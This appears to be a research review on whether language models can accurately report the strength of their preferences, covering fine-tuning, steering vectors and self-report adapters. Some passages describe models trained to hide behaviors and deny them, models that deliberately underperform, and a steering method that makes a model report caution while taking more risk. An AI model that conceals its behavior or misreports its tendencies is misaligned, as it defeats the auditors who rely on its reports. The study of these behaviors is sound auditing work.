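The newer work also has a weakness. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making more than 100 choices in a row can tire people and push them toward deciding on a single attribute. That would fit the homes studies, where many participants did this. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated, low-stakes choices may have encouraged simple strategies that are easier to report.

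A shorter task gave a lower figure. *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2023) describes a study in which 272 people made 14 choices, each between three homes with six attributes, and then stated the weights they had used. The average correlation between the stated weights and those estimated from the choices was 0.65, and 0.68 among the 239 people who repeated the task the next day. Using the stated weights instead of the estimated ones would have changed the predicted choice about 15% of the time.

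The correlation of 0.65 is a better measure than the 0.80 of how well participants knew the strength of their preferences. They stated their weights as percentages that had to add up to 100, and a percentage has no sign. Knowing that they preferred a larger home to a smaller one therefore couldn't raise the correlation unless they also knew how much size mattered compared with the other attributes. The estimated weights were also fairly unstable, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the two days. If that is a fair measure of their reliability, the noise ceiling was about 0.77, and participants came reasonably close to it.

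All of these figures are hard to compare with those for GPT-4o because the tasks differed, in some ways favoring people and in others the models. People could remember the choices they had just made, whereas the models had no record of theirs. To measure how much such a record helps, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all 100 choices made by one person, asked them to report that person's weights and paid them for accuracy. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. An outsider with a list of choices and some common sense could therefore achieve much of the human accuracy for homes. The models had no list, and common sense couldn't help them because their weights were random, so their task was harder in this respect.

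Other differences favor the models. Each model score uses the average of ten replies, while a person rated each attribute once in each of three formats. The models also reached 0.75, the figure closest to human performance, only after the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of correct reports, and the people had no such practice.

The scores for people and models also measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and then averaged them, but the figures for the models pool the weights of all 100 characters. A person who ignored most of the nine attributes could also score well just by reporting which ones they ignored. The models could rarely do this, because their target weights were drawn at random and few were close to zero.

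### Whether a model that speaks for Macbeth is describing itself

One could object that the reports aren't self-reports, since every weight in the experiment belongs to a character. A model that reports how much Macbeth cares about ceiling height might only be stating what it learned about Macbeth, just as the model fine-tuned on distances could state that City 50337 was Paris.

The objection has some force, but the model makes Macbeth's choices, so the tendency to pick condos with low ceilings when acting for him belongs to the model. The researchers compare the model's reports with that tendency, including any ways the tendency differs from the target weights. By the definition used here, the tendency is a learned preference, though the model shows it only in a particular role.

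The models may not have tied the weights to the characters. Each character chose only one kind of product, and no two characters chose the same kind. A model could therefore get all of Thor's training examples right by learning how to choose refrigerators and ignoring his name. One could test this by having Macbeth choose a refrigerator and checking whether the model still applied the weights it had learned with Thor.

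The researchers used characters to keep the 100 sets of choices distinct and to avoid a conflict with earlier training that may have taught the models to deny having preferences. They don't consider the characters essential. In later experiments they instead instructed the model how to make its own choices and found similar results, but they don't report correlations for these experiments. Atkinson and colleagues kept the characters, so their figures don't help to check this finding.

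If the later results hold up, they show that the ability doesn't depend on role-play. They don't fully rule out memorization, because a model could memorize "I care little about price when choosing a condo" just as it could memorize a sentence about Macbeth. Whether the weights are Macbeth's or the model's, researchers still have to check that an attribute reported at 80 affects the choices more than one reported at 20.

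## Models asked how much risk they take

Attitude to risk is easier to test than a set of attribute weights, because one number can describe it. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure sum that a chooser finds as good as the gamble. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average, so an agent with a certainty equivalent of $30 is cautious, and one with a certainty equivalent of $80 likes risk. Researchers can measure this number in dollars from choices between gambles and sure sums, whereas choices between apartments reveal only the ratios between weights. They can therefore find that one model's certainty equivalent is $20 lower than another's for the same gamble, and check whether the models' reports differ by the same amount.

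In the best-known result, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on risky choices can lead them to describe themselves as risk-seeking (cited in Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*). Models fine-tuned on cautious choices described themselves as cautious. These self-descriptions give the direction of a model's preference but not its strength. Testing whether models can also report strength requires models that lean the same way to different degrees.

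### Why two opposite groups can't show strength

Suppose researchers fine-tune 20 models, ten to like risk and ten to avoid it, and the training works better on some than on others. For the $100 coin flip, the risk-seeking models end up with certainty equivalents spread evenly between $60 and $90, and the cautious ones between $10 and $40. Each model then rates its own appetite for risk from 0 to 100.

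If every risk-seeking model answers 80 and every cautious model answers 20, the reports contain nothing about strength. Yet the correlation across all 20 models is

r = m / √(m² + s²)

where *m* is half the distance between the two group averages and *s* is the standard deviation within each group. Here *m* is $25 and *s* is about $8.70, so r is 0.94. This is even higher than the 0.87 that a direction-only report scores on evenly spread attribute weights, because no model falls near the middle. Moving the groups further apart would push the correlation closer to 1.

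Now suppose each model reports its certainty equivalent with a random error that has a standard deviation of 15 points. These reports do convey strength, but their correlation across all 20 models is lower.

| Report | Correlation across all 20 models | Correlation within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.94 | None |
| Strength, with random error | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The correlation within each group therefore tests how well models report the strength of their preferences. With only ten models in a group, researchers could easily miss a true correlation of 0.50. A more sensitive test is to subtract each group's average from its members' scores, which removes the gap between the groups, and then correlate the remaining differences across all 20 models.

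### Models trained to three levels of risk

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, came close to running this test. They trained copies of each of six open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on choices between lotteries. For example, one lottery might offer a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200, and the other a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 70% chance of $50. The training examples showed only which option to choose.

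A standard formula from economics generated the answers. It converts each payoff *x* into a utility

u(x) = (x¹⁻ᵞ − 1) / (1 − γ), or log x when γ = 1

and favors the lottery with the higher average utility. A chooser with γ = 0 is neutral toward risk, a positive γ makes the chooser cautious and a negative γ makes the chooser risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues trained separate copies with γ at −5, 0.71 and 1. They then gave every copy a 13-question risk questionnaire from financial planning, on which a total of 23 to 28 counts as average and 33 or more as high.

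The certainty equivalents in the table show how much the three rules differ. Each is for an even chance of $200 or $800, which is worth $500 on average.

| Training rule | Certainty equivalent under the rule | Questionnaire score, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| γ = −5 (risk-seeking) | $713 | 29.5 |
| Original models, no such training | – | 26.0 |
| γ = 0.71 (slightly cautious) | $429 | 25.6 |
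| γ = 1 (more cautious) | $400 | 25.1 |

Risk-seeking training raised the scores of all six models, so the scores clearly reflected the direction of the training. The last two rows show that five of the six models also scored lower after the more cautious training than after the slightly cautious training, with an average difference of about half a point. The gap between the risk-seeking and slightly cautious copies was about eight times as large. The corresponding ratio for certainty equivalents is about ten, so the scores follow roughly the pattern that a questionnaire that tracked strength would produce.

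Chance could also produce this result. If the order of the two cautious copies were random, the probability that at least five of the six models had it right would be about one in nine. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The two cautious rules are too close together for a good test. Even if the copies trained on them got the same questionnaire scores, the scores would still correlate with the certainty equivalents of the three rules at more than 0.99, because the risk-seeking copies are so far from the rest.

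It is also unclear how differently the two cautious copies behaved. They agreed with their training rules on 85% to 94% of new choices, and the two rules favor the same lottery in most pairs, so their errors on the rest could hide much of the difference. A model's report should match the certainty equivalent implied by its own choices, but Wang and colleagues didn't estimate this for each trained model.

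Another problem is that some of the questionnaire's items are themselves gambles. One offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. A model trained on lotteries can answer this as it was trained to, without any knowledge of its own tendencies.

A second questionnaire avoids most of this overlap. The DOSPERT scale lists 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income on a horse race or riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and asks how likely the respondent is to do each one. Wang and colleagues gave it to trained copies of one model. The risk-seeking copy reported the most willingness to take financial risks, but the copies differed much less on ethical, health, recreational and social risks. The self-descriptions may have changed only where the questions resembled the training. They could also be accurate, since training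 on lotteries may have had little effect on the model's advice or choices about helmets, but nobody measured its behavior in the non-financial areas.

### Surveys and lotteries in released models

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested whether models that reported more appetite for risk also took more risk. They compared 54 models that six companies had released between January 2025 and July 2026, without training any themselves. They kept the 29 that were competent at basic questions about risk and gave consistent answers.

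Each model's survey score is its average answer on the DOSPERT scale, where 1 means "extremely unlikely" and 7 means "extremely likely". Each model was instructed to answer truthfully according to its own preferences. A second survey of 53 questions served as a check.

For the lottery score, the researchers asked the model to advise a user choosing between a gamble and a sure payment. They varied the payment to find the certainty equivalent, the amount at which the model switched to recommending the payment. The score for each gamble is the certainty equivalent minus the gamble's average value, divided by that average value. If a model switches at $350 when the gamble is a 50% chance of $1,000, its score for that gamble is (350 − 500)/500, or −0.30. The final score is the average across five gambles, with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.

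The prizes had to be this large because smaller ones revealed almost nothing about the models' attitudes to risk. When the prize was $10, 14 of the 29 models got exactly the score that comes from always taking the option with the higher average value. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that this tendency grew over time. For a coin flip that paid 20 tokens or nothing, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral in their set-up. If most models just calculate the average, their attitudes to small gambles barely differ, so their self-reports have little variation to match.

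Fish and colleagues found no significant correlation between the surveys and the lotteries. The scores they published for individual models give a correlation of about 0.04 between the DOSPERT survey and the large lotteries.

This is a test of strength, although the researchers didn't present it as one. All 29 models averaged below the midpoint of the survey scale, with scores from 2.06 to 3.34, and all 29 had negative lottery scores, from −0.51 to −0.05. Because every model was on the cautious side of both measures, a correlation between them could only have come from differences in how cautious the models were. But how cautious a model was on the survey didn't predict how cautious it was in the lotteries.

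Claude Opus 5 had the fourth-highest appetite for risk on the survey but the third-lowest on the lotteries. On the survey, it rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at high water as 5 out of 7. In a lottery question, it advised the user to take a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average, because the user would almost certainly win nothing and regret it. The researchers suggest that the survey measures openness to experience while the lotteries measure caution about money. However, using only the survey's financial questions gave similar results.

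The survey is also about what the model itself would do, while the lottery prompt is about what someone else should do with their money. Turning down a gamble doesn't always reflect an attitude to risk, either. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person may prefer a small certain sum because a much larger one would be of little extra use to them. A model that takes this into account when advising a user could give cautious advice about a $10 million prize whatever its own attitude to risk.

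Survey scores were better predictors of ordinary advice. The researchers collected 508 dilemmas from 254 people, such as whether to pay for retraining in an unfamiliar career, and had the models respond. A model that scored one point higher on the survey was about five percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. In a separate task where models rated pairs of responses, the survey score correlated at 0.53 with a preference for the riskier one. The survey answers therefore do indicate degree, but only a little, since the most adventurous model on the survey would recommend the riskier option only about 6.5 percentage points more often than the least adventurous.

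These comparisons are between models that differ in many ways besides their attitude to risk, so they can't show whether a model's report depends on its risk-taking. To test that, researchers have to change one model's risk-taking and see whether its report changes.

### Adding a push toward risk inside the model

Kocielnik and colleagues used steering vectors instead of fine-tuning. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or fragment of a word in the text. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model is running. They can add the same vector while the model plays a game and, in a separate conversation, while it fills in a questionnaire. If one internal tendency governs both, a vector that shifts that tendency should change both how the model plays and how it answers.

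The researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and OLMo families. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and decides how many to turn over. Each good card adds points, and a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money, but the player loses it all if the balloon bursts. The models chose a number of cards or pumps in advance. The researchers read the probability that a model assigned to each possible answer and calculated how likely it was to choose more than half the maximum.

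The questionnaires were DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality test that never mentions risk. Earlier research on people had linked risk-taking to high extraversion and openness and to low neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so the researchers combined the five scores accordingly.

Most of the vectors came from a simple subtraction. The researchers recorded a model's average activations under a risky condition and subtracted its average activations under a cautious one. The conditions came from three kinds of source:

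- *Trait descriptions* portrayed a person who, for example, "seeks thrills and adventure", or one with a personality typical of risk-takers.
- *The model's own choices* involved no description at all. The researchers compared card layouts on which the model tended to turn many cards with layouts on which it tended to turn few.
- *Task instructions* told the model to take or avoid risk in a particular game, for example by flipping as many cards as possible.

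Even a meaningless vector disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers also added random vectors of matching strength and measured how much the results varied. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors. Each *cell* in their results is a combination of one method of making a vector, one model, and one game or questionnaire.

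| Source of the vector | Game cells moved | Typical effect on games | Questionnaire cells moved | Typical effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 to 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Hardly any | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 to 33.4 |

The effects are medians, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. Trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers without making them take more risk. Vectors from the models' own choices had a very large effect on the games and almost none on the questionnaires.

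Task instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on the games came from superficial cues. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to pick a large number. When the researchers removed the parts of the vector associated with such cues, only 32% of the effect on the games remained, compared with 74% for the vectors from the models' own choices.

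### What larger doses changed

The *dose* is the size of the push, measured in standard deviations of the model's normal variation in activations along the vector's direction. A dose of 1 adds one standard deviation at each of several middle layers, and a dose of 8 adds eight. The researchers applied every vector forward, toward risk, and in reverse, toward caution, and took the difference between the two results as the effect. Two vectors at the same dose can have very different effects on behavior.

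If a model's report depended on how much risk it took, a larger push on its conduct should produce a larger change in the report. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the size of the push, using doses from 0.5 to 8. With vectors from the models' own choices, the average effect on the games rose from 37 standard deviations to 108 at a dose of 3, then fell to 82 at a dose of 8 as the models' answers reached the limits of the games. The reports didn't follow these changes. The effect on the questionnaires stayed between 1.8 and 3.4 standard deviations at all doses, within the range of the random vectors.

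Trait descriptions failed in the opposite way, with an average effect on the games of no more than 1.3 standard deviations at any dose. The effects in a few cells were larger, but sometimes in the wrong direction. Two of these vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card game at doses of 2 and above.

The questionnaire answers shifted more when these vectors were applied more strongly. The researchers compared one trait vector, built from descriptions of thrill-seeking, with putting the same descriptions in the prompt. At doses of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the vector shifted the answers by 6%, 11%, 19% and 21% as much as the prompt did. The shift grew roughly in proportion to the dose before leveling off, so the answers can express degree as well as direction. However, they tracked the strength of an added description, not the amount of risk the model took.

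Trait descriptions in a prompt were typically 11 times as powerful as steering at a dose of 1, but they still affected the questionnaires far more than the games. Weak steering therefore doesn't explain why behavior in the games barely changed.

The researchers could also make a model's reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions. They combined a vector that affects the games with the reverse of one that affects the questionnaires. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made it report less risk while taking more, or report more while taking less. Someone with access to a model's activations could use this method to make a reckless model look cautious on a questionnaire.

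### Why training and steering may give different results

Fine-tuning models on risky choices changed what they reported, but adding a vector derived from a model's own choices didn't. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen an initially weak link between what a model reports and how it behaves. Fine-tuning adjusts many parts of the network over thousands of examples, and some of these changes could affect how the model describes itself as well as what it chooses.

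Adding a vector can sometimes change a model's self-reports as well as its behavior, so the contrast isn't simply between training and vectors. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) examined models fine-tuned to write insecure code or to manipulate a conversation partner into saying a particular word. A single added vector could reproduce the self-descriptions that this training had produced. The study tested whether models recognize a behavior, and it didn't cover risk or measure strength. But the result suggests that the source of the vector matters. A vector taken from the changes that fine-tuning makes could affect reports even though one taken from a comparison of card layouts does not. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that the self-awareness produced by such training weakens when the behavior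 appears only after a trigger.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a vector from a model fine-tuned to like risk and adding it to the original model at several strengths. If the model's certainty equivalents and its reported appetite for risk rose together at similar rates, that would be evidence that the same change affects the strength of both.

Another explanation is that the questionnaires asked about the wrong thing. Plunkett and colleagues asked models about the same kind of choice they had measured, but Kocielnik and colleagues changed how many cards a model would turn over and then asked it about skydiving, tax deductions and whether it was outgoing. The vectors from the models' own choices also kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched from one game to the other. A model that takes more risk only in the card game may be right to give the same answers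 about skydiving as before. Asking it how many cards it tends to turn over, compared with other players, would have been a fairer test of self-knowledge.

A model's answers to a questionnaire can also change without any self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of stimulating a model so that it is inclined to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It may answer "love" just because that word has become more likely. Similarly, a vector built from descriptions of thrill-seekers might raise the model's ratings on a questionnaire without the model detecting anything about its own attitude to risk.

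Measures of risk-taking agree poorly in people too. In a large 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues, cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, people's answers agreed across questionnaires, but their behavior in risk games correlated only weakly with those answers and across games. Among the human participants in the study by Fish and colleagues, survey scores explained 1.7% of the variation in whether they preferred riskier advice, and lottery choices explained 0.1%, even though some of the lotteries paid real money. For the 29 models, the survey explained 28%.

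In people, some of the disagreement comes from measurement error, because the same person plays differently from one round to the next. That kind of error can't explain the steering results, because the models' answer probabilities are the same every time they are read. The games themselves are a more likely cause. If a model's willingness to turn over cards is a poor predictor of how far it will pump a balloon, no single rating of its willingness to take risks could predict both, however accurate the model's self-reports were.

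## Training models to report their weights

Researchers can fine-tune a model on examples of correct descriptions of its preferences. In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues did this with the copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that had already learned 500 random attribute weights. The training raised the share of a model's choices that its reports would have predicted correctly from about two in three to just over three in four. The improvement could have come from better knowledge of the weights or from a better grasp of how to answer the question.

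### Practice on half of the characters

Each training example used the normal prompt for a report, such as a request for Macbeth's weights when choosing between two condos. The answer listed the five attributes with Macbeth's target weights. There were 50 examples, one per character, compared with the 5,000 choices that had instilled the preferences.

A model trained on Macbeth's weights could repeat them from memory, so the researchers tested it only on the other 50 characters. They then swapped the two halves, repeated the experiment and averaged the results, a procedure called two-fold cross-validation. The score covers all 100 characters, and every report comes from a copy of the model that was not trained on the right answer for that character.

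| Model | Preferences reported | Correlation before self-report training | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random, instilled by fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Random, instilled by fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary, not instilled | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary, not instilled | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Across the two models, the average improvement for random preferences had a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.29, so it was almost certainly not due to chance in which characters were tested.

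The researchers deliberately trained the model on target weights, even though the aim is to report behavioral ones. Suppose Macbeth's target weight for floor area is −40, but an ordinary taste for larger homes persists in the model's choices, so its behavioral weight is −25. A model trained to answer −25, and given similar examples for other characters, could learn to shift all its reports slightly toward common sense. Its score on new characters would rise even though it had no more information about its own choices. Training on target weights doesn't encourage this shift, because those weights are random.

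The training answers are slightly wrong because the models' choices don't match the target weights exactly. If GPT-4o learned to recite every target weight perfectly, its faithfulness would be only 0.84, and GPT-4o-mini's would be 0.87. The paper doesn't report whether the trained models' reports fit the target weights or the behavioral weights better. A better fit to the targets would suggest that the models were describing their training data rather than their behavior.

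The lower half of the table comes from the third experiment, which tested whether the training helped with preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers used 100 new characters with new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals, and had each model make 100 choices for each character. They gave the models self-report training on all 100 original characters. The average improvement was slightly larger than for random preferences, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.35.

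This is encouraging, since most of the preferences an auditor would want to know about are ones that nobody deliberately instilled. But these weights weren't assigned at random, so they are easier to guess. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal is probably close to common sense, and a different model could guess much of it. Atkinson and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest of the open models they tested reported their weights better than chance. They attribute this to common sense guiding both choices and reports. A simple check would be to score GPT-4o-mini's reports against GPT-4o's choices. If they fit almost as well as GPT-4o's own reports, the third experiment would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

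### Better knowledge or better use of the scale

The prompt has the model rate "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions" on a scale from −100 to 100, but doesn't explain what a negative number means. A model that strongly avoids noise could reasonably answer +90, because noise did weigh heavily in its decision. Fifty examples in which about half the numbers are negative might clear this up without changing the model's self-knowledge.

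Such a misunderstanding could account for the whole improvement. Suppose a model knows every weight exactly, but leaves out the minus sign for a share *p* of the negative ones. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, the correlation is

r = (1 − p) / √(1 − 0.75p²)

The correlation r is 0.54 when 52% of the minus signs are missing and 0.74 when 28% are missing. GPT-4o's gain could therefore come from omitting fewer minus signs. Something similar may happen with people, whose scores also rose when Morris and colleagues made several changes, including asking about direction more clearly.

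Learning to use extreme numbers is a less likely explanation, because the correlation ignores the overall scale. It would help only if the models had been compressing some answers more than others. The models could also have learned from the examples that these characters often have strange tastes, and stopped relying on common sense when unsure. That might explain the gain for random preferences, but not for ordinary ones, where common sense is useful. A better understanding of the scale would help with both, so the third experiment can't rule out that explanation.

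One control would be to train another copy of the model on the same 50 prompts, but with the weights shuffled between characters, so that Macbeth's condos were paired with the weights for Thor's refrigerators. This copy would learn the answer format and how common negative and extreme answers are, but nothing true about its own preferences. If its reports on new characters improved as much as those of the correctly trained copy, the improvement would not come from self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues report no such control, and no study using their task appears to have run one. Atkinson's team reused the task without any self-report training.

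However, mismatched training can't teach the model what a minus sign means if the numbers are unrelated to its preferences. A copy trained this way might fail to improve or learn to ignore its preferences, which would make the correctly trained copy look more self-aware than it is. A useful second control would be to train the model to turn a description of a character's tastes in the prompt, such as "hates noise and cares a little about rent", into numbers. This would teach the scale thoroughly without requiring the model to know anything about itself.

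Researchers could test whether the training improves reports of strength by training a copy of the model on answers that keep every sign correct but shuffle the sizes of each character's weights. This would train the copy to report direction but not strength. The result of 0.75 doesn't show whether reports of strength improved either, since correct signs with random sizes would score the same.

Researchers can test what a model has learned more directly by changing the quantity it reports. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, did this with single neurons, the units whose activity a network calculates as it processes text. They fine-tuned models to state how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. On new text, the reported numbers correlated highly with the neuron's real activity. They then replaced that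 activity with a random value while the model was running. For neurons in the network's later layers, the reports usually did not reflect the change, so the model must have been estimating the activity from other cues, such as the text itself. Reports followed the replaced values reasonably well only for early layers, and for words near the end of the text.

The solution was to replace the neuron's activity during training as well and use the replacement value as the correct answer. Reports then followed the changes much better and also became more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, where the model's usual cues presumably worked less well.

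None of this involves preferences, but it shows that training on correct numbers can produce accurate reports that don't depend on the thing they describe. An equivalent test for attribute weights would train a model to report its weights, then change Macbeth's preferences with a new set of choices. If the model still reported the old weights, it would be repeating memorized numbers.

### When the training changes the behavior

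The same network makes the choices and writes the reports, so fine-tuning it to report can also change how it chooses. Suppose a model answers yes to 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the questions in four categories. Researchers train it to state those numbers perfectly, but the training also shifts its answers, so the numbers no longer match its choices.

| Kind of question | Yes answers before training | Number the trained model states | Yes answers after training |
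|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 35 |

The reports have a correlation of 1 and no error when scored against the old behavior, but a correlation of 0.60 and an average error of 15 points when scored against the new behavior. The researchers could measure the new behavior and train on that, but the behavior might shift again. They are looking for a *fixed point*, a set of reports that is still true of the model after it has learned to give them. Li lists the practical options as updating the training answers continuously, updating them periodically, or keeping the original ones and hoping that the behavior doesn't change much.

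Blandfort and Pawar measured this shift in four models with yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behavior. They worded some questions so that "yes" affirmed the behavior and others so that "no" did. For each kind of behavior, they calculated how much more often a model affirmed it when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap reflects a tendency to agree. It differs greatly between models, so knowing about AI models in general doesn't help to predict it.

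A training example contains a few questions from one category, and the model has to predict how many out of 100 like them it would answer with yes. The correct answer is the model's own measured rate, such as 83. The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories they had left out of training.

| Model | Original model's reports and its behavior | Trained model's reports and its new behavior | Trained model's reports and the old behavior | Average shift in the gap |
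|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All columns except the last are correlations, with a noise ceiling of about 0.98. Llama's behavior shifted by 27 percentage points, which is large for a side effect. Gemma changed much less and came close to a fixed point after one round of training.

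The paper concludes that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but the figures, as the paper labels them, fit that conclusion better for Qwen. Llama's reports match its new behavior more closely than the old behavior its training answers were based on. This would fit a result by Zifan Guo and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, in which models trained on answers about their original selves ended up describing their changed selves. If this is common, outdated training answers may do less harm than the example above suggests.

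Self-report training can also change a model's behavior to match its reports. If researchers train a model to state a weight of −100 for noise and it then starts avoiding noise more strictly, its faithfulness rises even though it has discovered nothing about itself. Li would welcome this, because a model that behaves as it describes itself is easier to predict and control. Researchers can distinguish this change from better self-knowledge by measuring the model's choices before and after the self-report training and scoring the reports against both. It isn't clear whether Plunkett's team did so. They mention no new choices after that training when describing the second experiment, but in their statistical notes they refer to weights estimated both before and after it.

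Another problem is that training can make models easier for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar gave their trained models a test of whether decisions about people change with the person's demographic group. The correlation between Gemma's reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. But a forecast based only on how other models behave also improved, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14.

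### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by training on many models. They first fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviors, such as always choosing the cheapest home, playing down fire risks or bringing up tidal pools in any conversation. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that can be attached to a network or removed without changing the original network. They attached the adapter to one copy after another, adjusting it until each copy described its own behavior when asked.

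Every copy gets the same adapter, so if two copies give different correct descriptions, the difference must come from the copies themselves. Very simple adapters work too. In a smaller model, adding the same fixed list of numbers at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The team takes this as a sign that the models already contain the information and need only a small change to report it.

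To discourage the adapter from making up behaviors, the researchers added another round of training. Another model graded the adapter's reports from 1 to 10, and they trained the adapter to prefer reports with high grades.

The adapter worked well on models unlike those in its training. AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as quietly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right. On its own, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

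However, the scoring doesn't cover how strong a tendency is, and the adapter can get full marks on the test without even reporting the tendency's direction. For example, the grader's instructions describe a model that gives very long answers when a short one would do. The grader has to count the report "I have issues with response length" as correct, even though it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. During training, the same report earns 8 points out of 10.

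The team already has the models needed to test whether the adapter's reports reflect the strength of a habit. About 100 of the copies learned their habit from datasets in which only 6% to 15% of the examples showed it, depending on the copy. Researchers could measure how often each copy displays its habit and compare that with the adapter's reports.

The adapter's mistakes also support the concern that self-report training teaches models what a typical answer looks like. When attached to models without any of the trained behaviors, the adapter still tended to report behaviors from its training examples. The team also tested a version on two models that deliberately underperform. It reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers, compared with 16% for similar models that don't do this. But the details were often wrong, because the adapter described the password-protected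 abilities from its training instead of what these models do.

### How far the gains carry over

Plunkett and colleagues found that the gains from training carried over to new characters and products, but every test used the same prompt and five-number answer format. Such gains can be narrow. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models trained on their own yes-or-no answers how they would behave on up to four other tests, such as one on abandoning a correct answer under pressure. The average correlation between reports and behavior rose by at most 0.04 in any of the four models. Gemma's reports improved a lot on the demographic test but got worse on giving in to pressure.

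They also trained models on 30,000 examples of a different task, predicting some feature of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on kinds of behavior it hadn't practiced rose from 46% to 74%. Its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.18 before and 0.19 after.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that they haven't tested. When a model reads a prompt, it may already be computing the start of its reply, so training only has to connect that information to the report. But the model doesn't compute its rate of saying yes across hundreds of prompts while it answers a single one, so training can only add a stored fact about each kind of question, which doesn't help with other kinds. Attribute weights could fall between these cases. Each choice between apartments depends on how much weight the model gives to noise, so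 that information might be available whenever the model compares two options. This might be why practice on 50 characters helped with 50 others, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training on attribute weights.

Tang and colleagues found that training a model to report single neurons' activity generalized in a similarly limited way. The model could report a neuron's activity at positions in the text it hadn't been trained on, but not for neurons or layers left out of the training.

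A test of whether models can compare strengths gave a mixed result. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) trained small models to identify which of ten sentences had a steering vector added to it. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from 10%, the rate expected from guessing, to 61%. The researchers then added the vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked where it was stronger, which the training had not covered. At best, training raised the same model's average from 30% to 52%. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the model went from choosing the weaker vector too often to doing no better than chance, though the researchers call this generalization. At the most favorable layer and strengths, it did improve from 50% to 100%. The two larger models already reached 100% at their best settings without training, and their averages stayed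 below 50% in the main comparison. All these models were judging the strength of a signal the researchers had added, which is quite different from judging the strength of their own learned preferences.

The evidence for self-report training is strongest when the test closely resembles the training, for example when new characters choose between options described by five numbers. The adapter's results extend to much less familiar models, but its scoring would not distinguish a model that always buys the cheapest home from one that only slightly prefers a lower price.

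## What happens inside models that report accurately

A model that avoids noise and reports doing so might be describing the process behind its choices or repeating something it learned alongside them. Either way, it could give noise the same weight of −100. To tell the two apart, several groups have looked at which parts of a network produce the choices and which produce the reports.

### Two routes from training to report

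The explanations differ in what causes the report:

- *Introspection:* training → decision process → choices and report
- *Cached self-knowledge:* training → decision process → choices, and separately training → stored description → report

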